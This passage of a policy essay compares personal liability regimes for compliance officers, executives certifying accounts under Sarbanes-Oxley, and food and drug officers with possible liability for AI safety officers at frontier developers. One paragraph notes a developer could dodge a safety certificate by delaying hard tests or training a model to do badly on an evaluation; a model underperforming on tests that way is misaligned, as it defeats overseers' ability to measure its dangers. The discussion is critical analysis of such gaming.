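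The SEC explained a similar decision in 2018. The compliance chief of Pennant Management had warned about the risk of dealing with certain counterparties and repeatedly asked for more resources. The firm instead cut $80,000 it had set aside for hiring compliance staff. Investors lost money, and the SEC charged the firm but not the compliance chief.

These decisions give compliance officers a good reason to put warnings and requests for more staff in writing, whereas the SolarWinds complaint gave security chiefs a reason not to. But officers would need to know in advance that such records would count in their favour, and most SEC cases end in settlements with negotiated wording. The City Bar calls explanations like the one in Pennant "relatively rare".

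### Thomas Haider and MoneyGram

MoneyGram lets customers send cash from one of its outlets to another. Between 2003 and 2008, swindlers told people, often elderly, that they had won a lottery or qualified for a loan and had to pay taxes or fees in advance. The victims sent the money through MoneyGram, and some of the outlets that paid it out took part in the fraud.

Thomas Haider was MoneyGram's chief compliance officer and oversaw its fraud department and its work against money laundering. He admitted the main facts when he settled the case against him in 2017, and *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, sets them out. By March 2007, his fraud department had given him a draft policy for disciplining or closing outlets with a high risk of fraud. The sales department objected, and MoneyGram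 did not adopt the policy while he worked there.

In April 2007 the fraud department gave Haider and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets and recommended closing specific ones. The 49 accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud on transfers to Canada in the previous six months. One man ran four of them, which had 150 fraud reports and more than $300,000 in customer losses. Haider had the final say on closing outlets for fraud. After the sales department objected, he left the vast majority of the 49 open.

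He also organised his departments so that the analysts who wrote suspicious activity reports generally did not see the fraud department's totals for each outlet. MoneyGram never filed a report on many of the outlets with a disproportionate number of complaints. FinCEN said this deprived law enforcement of information it could have used to break up the networks.

#### How a company's duty became his

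MoneyGram admitted its own violations in 2012 and forfeited $100 million. In December 2014, FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider personally and asked a court to enforce it and to ban him from working at financial institutions. The law allows $25,000 for each day without an effective programme, so FinCEN could have imposed $4.75 million for the 190 days it counted, plus penalties for the missing reports.

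Haider replied that the law requires "each financial institution" to have a programme, so only MoneyGram could break it. He pointed out that the neighbouring clause, on suspicious transactions, mentions officers and employees. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument in January 2016, in *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Haider*. Judge David Doty cited the Bank Secrecy Act's penalty provision, which covers any "partner, director, officer, or employee" who wilfully violates the Act, except for violations of two sections. Neither section contains the duty to run a programme.

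An AI law could create personal liability in the same way. Even if it places every safety duty on the developer, a general penalty clause that mentions officers and employees may be enough to make the person who runs the safety programme liable. Legislators who want to exempt safety officers, or to punish only those who lie, would have to say so in that clause.

Doty decided only that the case could go ahead. He made no finding on whether Haider had acted wilfully, and no court did, because the parties settled in May 2017. Haider agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at money-transfer companies for three years. The payment appeared to be the largest penalty FinCEN had ever imposed on an individual, according to Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017).

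The settlement came nine years after Haider left MoneyGram. He also claimed that the government had leaked its investigation to the press and that his later employer fired him as a result, before any court had considered the case.

#### Was he a scapegoat?

The City Bar counts Haider's case among those in which regulators held only the compliance officer personally accountable. It asks what an officer should do when management overrules her or gives her too few staff. She can resign, which may make the problem worse, or stay and risk being liable for it.

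That dilemma is real, but it doesn't describe Haider's situation well. He had the authority to close the outlets, at least on paper, and specific evidence about which ones to close. He also didn't need the sales department's agreement to show his own analysts the fraud figures. The stronger complaint is that a rule covering only the compliance officer gives sales managers no reason to stop pressuring that officer. The managers who resisted the closures had a commercial reason to keep the outlets open.

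An AI safety officer could end up in Haider's position if a product team objected to a delay and she let the release go ahead. If a law also required her to report serious test results to a regulator, she could do so even if she failed to delay the release.

### The profession's proposed test

The City Bar's framework lists questions for the SEC to ask before it charges a compliance officer over her professional duties. Under the framework, the SEC should establish for a wholesale failure that she made no good-faith effort, that the failure concerned a central part of the programme, and that it lasted for some time or she had several chances to fix it. The duty should also have been specific and covered by SEC rules or guidance, and there should be an aggravating factor, such as ignoring an earlier warning from the regulator. Too little staff, money or authority would count in her favour,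 as would cooperation with the investigation.

Most of these questions would help an honest officer predict whether she was at risk of being charged. The City Bar's proposals on fraud and obstruction are more generous to officers than they need to be. The City Bar would have the SEC show that a compliance officer "added value" to a fraud before charging her, partly out of sympathy for people who joined the wrong firm and were afraid to leave without another job. But an officer who knows about a fraud may help it a great deal just by keeping quiet, even if she adds nothing to it.

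The framework had some support inside the SEC, where Commissioner Hester Peirce had called for one in 2020. The NSCP, compliance officers' professional body, also backed it, and in its *Firm and CCO Liability Framework* (2023) asked regulators to look earlier and more closely at whether the firm had supported its compliance staff. But in an October 2023 speech, Grewal still used Ceresney's three situations. Intelligize's *CCO Liability Becomes Hot Topic in Compliance Circles* quotes him as saying that the agency had no interest in pursuing people who act in good faith and after reasonable inquiry. The next director could abandon a position stated in a speech more easily than a published policy.

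### FINRA's line between advising and supervising

In *Regulatory Notice 22-10* (2022), FINRA told brokers that a chief compliance officer's role is "advisory, not supervisory". The duty to supervise staff belongs to the firm and its president, who can delegate it to managers. FINRA charges a compliance officer with poor supervision only if the firm gave her supervisory responsibilities and she failed to carry them out reasonably.

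Even then, the regulator may not charge the compliance officer. It considers whether she ignored several warning signs and whether customers were likely to suffer. Factors in her favour include having too few staff or too many other duties, having responsibilities that the firm defined badly, and having raised these problems with the firm's leaders. The regulator also considers whether it would be more appropriate to charge the president or a line manager.

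This approach is appealing for a job like the safety officer's because liability goes with the power to prevent harm. An adviser whom the chief executive ignores is not punished for the chief executive's decision. The president also remains responsible unless he has delegated a task sensibly and has no reason to think it is going badly, so he cannot escape responsibility by appointing someone and then ignoring the work.

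But the test also gives the officer a reason to avoid authority. Suppose the president of a brokerage firm asks the compliance chief to approve every new product before staff can sell it. She would probably do this well, and customers would be safer. But she would also become a supervisor, answerable for each bad product she approved. If she only writes memos about the products, FINRA's supervision rule does not apply to her.

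A compliance officer may become a supervisor without formally accepting the role. FINRA says a firm can designate a supervisor by implication or in an emergency, for example by asking the compliance chief to review trading in customers' accounts. An officer who steps in during a crisis therefore takes on a risk of personal liability that she could have avoided by not helping. The City Bar warns that charges against compliance officers make them withdraw from the deep involvement in the business that regulators want. Its own framework also discourages that involvement, because it treats a lack of authority as a mitigating factor, so an officer who gains authority loses part of her defence.

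Under FINRA's test, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would count as a supervisor, because he approves releases, and OpenAI's head of preparedness would count as an adviser. Anthropic could then protect its officer from personal liability by removing his authority over releases, which is the most valuable part of the job. A developer writing a new job description would be tempted to leave that authority out.

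A statute could fix the safety officer's powers so that neither she nor her employer could bargain them away. It could also make her liable for conduct that requires no authority, such as hiding a test result or failing to pass on a warning, so that she could not reduce that risk by choosing a weaker role. The chief executive would still have to answer for overruling her. Otherwise, he would have an incentive to keep her role purely advisory and ignore her advice.

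### The SEC's priorities in 2025 and 2026

The SEC has become less interested in compliance failures that did not hurt anyone. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to concentrate on "genuine harm and bad acts". In *SEC Under New Leadership*, Lundy, Nelson and Beck (2026) expect fewer cases based only on breaches of compliance rules. They report that actions against investment advisers and their representatives fell by about 30% in 2025. In April 2026, Holland & Knight described the agency's approach to compliance failures without fraud as pragmatic. The SEC also has less capacity to pursue such cases, having lost hundreds of enforcement staff in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*.

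Compliance officers who deceive the SEC evidently still risk enforcement action, even under a lenient administration. The agency brought several cases against investment advisers' chief compliance officers in 2025, according to Willkie's *Recent SEC Enforcement Cases Against Chief Compliance Officers* (2025). In two of them, the officers had covered up earlier errors and omissions in documents they gave to SEC examiners, according to Mondaq's *SEC Intensifies Scrutiny of Chief Compliance Officers*.

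Cases against individuals in general are also a larger part of the SEC's work. Nearly nine in ten of the standalone actions it filed under Atkins and his acting predecessor in the 2025 fiscal year charged at least one person, the National Law Review reports. In February 2026, Margaret Ryan, then the enforcement director, still listed compliance failures that endanger investors or markets among her three priorities, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Enforcement Division Director Ryan Details Enforcement Priorities in Los Angeles Speech* (2026).

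Ryan has since left. The division had three leaders in twelve months, though Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) finds that their public statements had much in common. An officer cannot rely on that consistency lasting. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, longer than a presidential term, so a stricter SEC could still pursue some of what an officer does now. New SEC priorities also don't affect the Treasury's case against Haider as a precedent, because that case rests on the Bank Secrecy Act.

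### How large is the risk?

The best figures come from FINRA, which brought nearly 440 actions over poor supervision from 2018 to 2021 and charged compliance chiefs in 28 of them. In 18 of those 28, the compliance chief was also the firm's chief executive or president, which leaves 10 cases against compliance chiefs who held neither post.

FINRA regulated roughly 3,500 firms in that period. If each had one compliance chief, about one in 500 faced a supervision charge in a given year. For chiefs who did not also run their firm, the same calculation gives about one in 1,400. The actual rate was somewhat higher, because at many small brokers the same person does both jobs, so this group had fewer than 3,500 people.

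The SEC's numbers are vaguer. Grewal said in 2023 that only a handful of its cases, out of well over 1,000, had involved compliance personnel, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Enforcement Director Clarifies Compliance* (2023). The agency's annual statistics sort cases by type of violation, not by the defendant's job, so they do not show how many compliance officers it charged for wholesale failure and how many for lying.

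Compliance officers worry far more than these figures suggest. The City Bar cites annual surveys from 2016 to 2018 by the law firm DLA Piper, in which 74% of compliance chiefs were at least somewhat concerned about personal liability. In the 2016 survey, two-thirds said they would think more carefully about future jobs because of it.

As a rough estimate, suppose a charge would cost an officer $2 million in future earnings. With a 1-in-1,400 chance of being charged each year, her expected loss is about $1,400 a year. FINRA's count excludes SEC cases, money-laundering cases like Haider's and charges of giving regulators false documents, so suppose the true risk is five times higher. Her expected loss would be about $7,000 a year, which an employer could cover with a modest pay rise.

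There are good reasons to worry more than the low average rate of charges suggests. Few people can spread the risk of losing a career, and an investigation can leave an officer with legal fees and lost sleep even if it ends without a charge. The danger also varies by firm. A compliance chief may face almost none at a well-run bank and a great deal at a struggling broker with no staff. The City Bar argues that the danger can be high at the firms where a capable officer would do the most good. If such an officer turns down a job there for a safer one, the average rate of charges won't reflect the loss.

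The surveys do not show that liability often drives compliance officers out. Like the polls of security chiefs, they measure worry rather than resignations, and their sponsor advises companies on the risk. Even the City Bar, which warned that liability could drive people out, wrote in 2020 that the profession "remains staffed with highly qualified and motivated professionals". That was five years after the BlackRock case and three after Haider's settlement.

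AI safety officers would have even less to reassure them when a law on their liability first took effect. There would be no record of past charges, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, most officers would know the first one prosecuted. A regulator could easily publish its reasons for not charging an officer, as the SEC did in Pennant, and the other officers would learn from them what to do.

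## Executives who sign for company accounts: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief of every company listed in the United States to sign personally for what the company tells investors in its regular reports. This puts the risk on the two people with the most control over the accounts, whereas compliance chiefs often answer for decisions they had no power to make. Congress passed the Act in July 2002, after huge accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, had told Congress that he was not an accountant and had believed the figures were accurate.

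### What the two executives sign

The Act requires two certifications. The first comes from section 302, which the SEC put into force in August 2002 through the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*. In each report, both executives state that:

- they have read it
- as far as they know, it contains no false statement about anything important to investors, and omits nothing that would make it misleading
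- as far as they know, the accounts fairly present the company's finances
- they are responsible for its disclosure controls and have evaluated whether these work
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by people who run those controls.

Disclosure controls are the procedures that get information to the people writing the report. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission*, a review of the rule by Congress's auditors, says they are meant to ensure that the company records, processes and summarises whatever it has to disclose. They cover more than the accounting controls, which the SEC failed to extend to cybersecurity in the SolarWinds case. At a listed AI developer, they ought to alert the chief executive to any bad safety result that investors would want to know about.

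The words "as far as they know" protect an executive whose staff deceived her. Alone, they would also protect an executive who deliberately avoided finding out, but she has also certified the company's controls for reporting problems to her. If nobody had a way to tell her about failed tests, that part of her certificate was false.

Section 906 requires both executives to sign a separate certificate, backed by criminal law, that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances. According to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, which reproduces the statute, an executive who signs knowing that the report falls short faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If she does so "willfully", the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. Courts usually take "willfully" to mean that the defendant also knew she was breaking the law, although few people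 who knowingly sign a false report could think it was legal. An executive who signs a false report through carelessness commits neither offence.

The Act goes much further with bonuses. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, section 304 lets the SEC recover the bonuses and share profits that the chief executive and finance chief received in the year after the faulty accounts were first issued. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court held that this applies even to executives who took no part in the misconduct. Another appeals court ruled in 2010 that a company cannot indemnify them for what they repay. Liability without fault is easier to accept when an executive loses only pay that the misconduct may have inflated.

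### Passing the signature down

The chief executive of a large company cannot check all its figures herself, so many companies use sub-certification, which the Act does not require. Before each report, the finance department sends division heads a letter or questionnaire. Each head confirms that her part of the report is accurate and lists any exceptions, often after collecting similar letters from her own managers. A disclosure committee, which the SEC recommended in 2002, decides which exceptions belong in the report. The chief executive and chief financial officer then sign. At an AI developer, the head of testing could sign for the test results and the safety officer for the description of the model's dangers.

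Supporters think this pushes information upward, because a manager who knows of a problem must either report it or lie in writing. There is some support for this in the case of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, where the signing requirement helped expose the fraud. The finance chief, Weston Smith, balked at certifying the accounts in August 2002, just after the Act passed. He signed the false accounts anyway, but went to federal prosecutors seven months later, in March 2003, and the fraud collapsed.

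Sub-certification can also be read less favorably, as a way to spread blame. A chief executive with forty signed letters can say she relied on them, and the people who signed have less protection and probably smaller legal budgets. In *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, Feng, Ge, Luo and Shevlin (2011) compared US companies that the SEC had accused of manipulating their accounts with similar companies it had not. Chief executives at the accused companies had more power and stood to gain more from their shares than those at the other companies, but the finance chiefs did not stand to gain unusually much. The researchers conclude that finance chiefs mostly gave in to pressure from above. A head of testing would be at least as easy to pressure.

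Both readings can be true of the same company, and because the letters are private, outsiders can rarely tell which effect is larger. The letters' wording probably matters. TSB's executives signed near-identical attestations before its failed computer migration, and the board learned little from them. A letter is harder to sign without thinking if the signer must list every unfinished test and every known way around a safeguard. It would also help if the company gave the disclosure committee the original letters rather than a summary by someone who wanted the launch to go ahead.

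### Did investors and executives behave differently?

The SEC ran something close to an experiment just before the Act passed. On 27 June 2002, two days after WorldCom admitted its fraud, the agency ordered the leaders of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. Most had until 14 August. If investors had doubted the accounts and trusted the oath, share prices should have risen when executives signed.

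*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared companies that certified their accounts with companies that did not, and found that certification had little effect on share prices. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found a positive reaction for the 42 banking groups covered by the certification order. Outsiders find a bank's loans difficult to value, so investors may have learned more from a bank executive's oath. That is mildly encouraging for AI developers, whose models are also difficult to assess from outside, but 42 companies in one turbulent summer are a small sample. The results also do not show whether the oath made anyone more honest.

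Studies of manipulated earnings come closer to that. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys followed about 8,000 US companies from 1987 to 2005. They estimated how much companies inflated reported profits through accounting estimates, such as assuming that more customers will pay their bills, and through real business decisions. Those decisions included cutting research, offering discounts to bring sales forward, and overproducing to lower the reported cost of each unit. Manipulation through estimates rose until 2002 and then fell significantly, while manipulation through real decisions had been declining and then rose significantly.

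Companies seem to have replaced some accounting tricks with decisions that were legal but potentially more harmful. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) makes this plausible. It surveyed about 400 finance executives, mostly after the Act. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project. An executive who does either can truthfully certify the resulting profit.

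The same substitution could happen with safety certificates. Suppose an officer must certify that no released model exceeded a danger threshold. She could order further work on a model that failed, as the law intends. She could also schedule the hardest test for after the release, give the testers less time, or have the model trained to do badly on that test. None of these tactics would make the certificate false, so the rule would have to cover how and when the developer tests, as well as the result.

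Wang (2010), in *Increased Disclosure Requirements and Corporate Governance Decisions*, found that after the Act, finance chiefs at companies with weak controls earned less and were more often forced out. Those at companies with strong controls earned more, with no significant change in forced departures. Employers apparently used the newly disclosed information about controls to reward and punish executives without prosecutors being involved. This doesn't settle whether personal liability deters good candidates, because forced departures don't count people who never applied.

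### Was it the signature or the audit?

None of these comparisons of periods before and after 2002, including Cohen and colleagues', isolates the effect of the signatures, because other things changed around the same time. The Act also created a public body to inspect auditors, stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and strengthened audit committees. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had just collapsed, and the technology boom that had made inflated profits so rewarding was over.

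Section 404 took effect late enough that its effects can be separated from those of the other reforms. It requires management to report on financial controls every year, under rules the SEC adopted in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). At larger companies, outside auditors must also assess those controls. These requirements began in late 2004, more than two years after executives started signing certificates. In the first year, roughly one larger company in six reported a serious weakness. Many of these companies' executives had already signed several certificates without mentioning the weakness.

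The executives may have signed in good faith, since a company that has never tested a control does not know whether it works. Having to sign had not, on its own, made them look hard enough. Executives at small companies also had to sign from 2002, but their companies did not have to produce the management report until the end of 2007, and Congress later exempted them permanently from the auditor's assessment. *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?* (Kinney and Shepardson, 2011) found that small companies also reported many more weaknesses once management had to assess controls formally, even without the auditor's assessment.

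This is the best available evidence about signatures, and it suggests that a signature does much more when the law also specifies what the signer must check. Even with both, *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that among companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, only a minority had reported the weakness at the time.

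### Richard Scrushy and the missing prosecutions

In 2003 federal prosecutors charged HealthSouth's founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in the first case against a chief executive under section 906. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty, and all five of the company's former finance chiefs testified for the prosecution. Scrushy's lawyers argued that these people had committed the fraud, hidden it from him and then blamed him in return for lighter sentences. In June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts, including false certification. Smith, who had exposed the fraud, went to prison for 27 months.

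That is an uncomfortable precedent for a safety officer. The law was meant to stop bosses from defending themselves by saying they did not know, but in its first big test that defence worked, while Smith, the subordinate who came forward, was punished. The cases differed because Smith had admitted his guilt. In 2009 a state judge, applying the lower standard of proof for civil cases, did order Scrushy to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion.

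Criminal cases for false certification have remained rare, partly because section 906 adds little to prosecutors' other options. To convict, they must prove that the executive knew the report was wrong, and an executive who knew that has usually committed securities fraud as well. The same Act set the maximum sentence for securities fraud at 25 years, five more than for wilful false certification. The SEC brings civil claims over false certificates more often, normally alongside other charges.

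Smith's panic in August 2002 suggests that a rule can affect behaviour even if prosecutors rarely use it. But the deterrent probably weakened as executives saw how few people faced charges. Day to day, the certificate is useful more because it requires an executive to ask questions four times a year, whether or not anyone is prosecuted.

### Which AI developers' executives sign?

Companies take on these duties when they list on the stock market, and some previously private companies did so in 2026. Anthropic began trading on 19 November, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion Elon Musk's SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX had bought xAI earlier in the year.

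OpenAI is preparing to follow. It has filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In August its finance chief told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By November its president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

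| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Who certifies its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November | Its own chief executive and finance chief |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June | SpaceX's |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, long listed | Alphabet's |
| Meta | Long listed | Its own |
| OpenAI | Private, planning to list | Nobody yet |

No safety officer signs these certificates. At Alphabet, even the head of Google DeepMind doesn't sign. The signature is more directly connected to safety work at Anthropic, because AI is its whole business and its chief executive also decides on releases.

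Anthropic's executives have probably not signed a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate yet, because the Act's two certificates accompany quarterly and annual reports. They should sign the first with the annual report for 2026, due in early 2027. Newly public companies also have until their second annual report to assess their financial controls.

A company's sale of shares also exposes its executives to personal liability. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which investors relied on when deciding to buy, states that the SEC has not ruled on its accuracy. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the chief executive, the finance chief and most of the board must sign the document. Investors who lose money because of an important false statement can sue the signatories and directors without proving that they knew it was false. Each person's main defence is that she investigated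 reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate. Anthropic's leaders therefore already face something close to a reasonable-steps standard for anything the company told investors about safety.

### What Anthropic told its investors about safety

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In them, Anthropic warns investors that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" and that advanced systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

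Executives are liable for leaving out an important risk but rarely for listing one too many, so lawyers tend to list everything, and a long filing is not necessarily a candid one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found much of Anthropic's filing repetitive and thought it understated both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Such defensive documentation is common, but investors are still better off with the warnings than without them.

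Anthropic made a much more specific disclosure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning roughly that AI is greatly speeding up the development of better AI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company added to its filing that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Eight days later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

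If a company made the first of those statements in a certified quarterly report while its executives knew it had already crossed the threshold, their certification would be false. This would be difficult to prove, because the definition depends partly on forecasts and Anthropic's policy lets its Responsible Scaling Officer decide how to interpret it. The best evidence would be a dated note from that officer stating a conclusion. A sub-certificate would provide one every quarter and make it harder for the chief executive to say nobody had told her.

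### What the signature leaves out

A certificate covers what the company puts in its periodic reports, or should have put there. It does not cover the safety framework on the company's website, a risk report published the same day as a model, or a launch announcement. A lie in any of these could still be securities fraud if investors relied on it.

The test is also whether something matters to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else. The two kinds of risk overlap in a disaster big enough to ruin the company. They overlap much less for a flaw that slightly raises the chance of an attack on strangers, and shareholders in a company worth $1.5 trillion would barely notice many failures.

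Above all, disclosure law does not stop an executive from truthfully certifying that her company's next model might help to kill people and then releasing it. Liability for the certificate gives her a reason to be honest, but any reason to be careful comes from how investors, customers or regulators respond. Investors' response may carry limited weight at Anthropic, because the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, so disciplining an executive who signed carelessly would fall to the directors it chose.

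### Accounts have a rulebook

The main difficulty with a law requiring someone to certify safety, as executives certify accounts, is that safety lacks the settled standards that accounting has. Accountants disagree about estimates, such as how many loans will go bad, but detailed rules govern when they record a sale and how they value a debt. An independent auditor then checks the work by published methods. When an executive certifies that the accounts "fairly present" the company's finances, a court can compare the accounts with these standards.

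AI safety has few standards like those in accounting. Test results depend on how hard the testers try, and no rule sets how much effort is enough. A certificate that a model is "acceptably safe" would therefore be an opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. An officer who certified that her safeguards were adequate would be protected if she believed it, but not if she hid that her own testers had broken them the week before.

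A workable certificate would state only facts that two people could check and agree on: which tests the team ran, on which version of the model, how long they took, and who received the results. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Such a statement is only as precise as the rules it refers to.

Section 302's duty to tell the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses would transfer to AI developers more easily than the rest of the section. A safety officer would certify that she had told the board and an outside evaluator about every serious weakness her team had found. Checking whether she left one out would not require an agreed measure of safety.

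## Medicines: executives liable without fault and the person who releases each batch

Under US food and medicines law, a court can convict a senior executive over a contaminated product she knew nothing about. This is much harsher than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which an executive who carelessly signs false accounts commits no crime. The rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, applies after something has gone wrong, to whoever had the power to prevent it. The European Union also intervenes earlier by requiring a trained professional, called the Qualified Person, to certify each batch of medicine before the manufacturer can sell it.

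### Dotterweich and the mislabelled drugs

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 bans companies from shipping adulterated or misbranded (roughly, wrongly labelled) food and drugs across state lines. A violation is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison, and prosecutors need not prove that the defendant knew about it. If they prove intent to defraud or mislead, it becomes a felony punishable by up to three years.

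The doctrine began with the prosecution of Dotterweich, the president of a small drug wholesaler in Buffalo, New York. His company bought medicines from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label, and some were adulterated or misbranded. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. He argued that only the company could break this law, much as Haider later argued about MoneyGram. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Frankfurter reasoned that Congress preferred to put the hardship on people who could at least find out about the danger, rather than on the public, who were "wholly helpless". He declined to define which employees were responsible and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

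Justice Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal. He thought Congress should have to say clearly that it wanted people convicted of acts they took no part in. The punishment was mild, at $1,500 in fines and 60 days' probation.

The Act did exempt sellers from its penalties if they had received the goods in good faith and had a signed guarantee from the supplier that the goods complied. Dotterweich had no guarantee. A similar clause in an AI law would let a company that builds on a frontier developer's model rely on the developer's signature. However, the UK's bank regulator fined Abarca for trusting his supplier's assurance too easily.

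### Park and the rats in the warehouse

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found droppings along the walls and a bale of Jello that a rodent had chewed through. The FDA wrote to Park again. When inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but rodents were still contaminating food.

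Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates", and that after the second letter his head of legal affairs had told him the Baltimore manager was already dealing with the problem. He said he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination, he conceded that mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities and that the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

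An appeal court overturned Park's conviction because the jury could convict him without finding that he had done anything wrong. Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). They held that prosecutors must show that an officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and failed to do so. The Act requires such officers to find and fix violations and, above all, to set up measures that prevent them.

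The court also allowed an officer to argue that she was powerless to prevent the violation, because the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible". She has to produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had the power. Park had not asked the judge to put this defence to the jury. The justices doubted that it would have helped him, because a president could keep 16 warehouses free of rats even if nobody could supervise 874 shops from day to day.

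This makes the doctrine less strict than its reputation suggests. Justice Stewart, who dissented because he found the jury instructions circular, read the majority's standard as ordinary negligence. On that reading, an officer who did everything a competent person could have done should be acquitted. But she cannot count on an acquittal, because the majority never called its standard negligence and lawyers still disagree about what the case requires.

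At an AI developer, the defence would work much better for a safety officer who can only advise than for the chief executive who overrules her. The doctrine would also remove the incentive to stay ignorant, which the Uber case left in place, because under *Park* an officer with power over a release cannot defend herself by saying she never read the engineer's memo.

### DeCoster and the contaminated eggs

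Park was fined only $250, but the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, showed in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) that the doctrine could also lead to prison. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Tests of the hens and barns had found salmonella increasingly often since 2006, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. That year about 56,000 Americans fell ill. FDA inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building.

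Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and prosecutors accepted that no employee had known. The judge still sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine, finding that they had ignored the warning from the barn tests and knew that staff had bribed an inspector.

On appeal, the DeCosters argued that the Constitution forbids imprisoning people for someone else's offence. Two of the three judges upheld the sentences because the DeCosters had been negligent themselves. One of the two wrote separately that *Park* always requires negligence. The third judge thought prison required a guilty mind, and pointed out that the company did not have to follow the new salmonella controls until July 2010.

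That last objection would arise often in AI, where many tests are voluntary. But the DeCosters already had alarming results from a cheap test when they put off the more direct one. A safety officer would be in a similar position if they saw a model give partial help with a weapon in a quick trial and did not order the full evaluation, whether or not a law required that evaluation.

### How often prosecutors use it

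Prosecutors rarely use the doctrine against medical companies. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found that they had charged only 13 executives, from six drug and device companies, under it since 2000. All 13 were convicted, 11 of them after pleading guilty. *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten years of cases, including some against food companies, and concluded that prosecutors had mostly chosen officers who allegedly knew about the misconduct or took part in it. The table adds the chief executive of the opioid-treatment company Indivior (Ropes & Gray, *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea*, 2020).

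| Company | Officers' alleged knowledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue Pharma, opioid marketing | None alleged | Three executives paid $34.5 million in total and lost access to federal health programmes |
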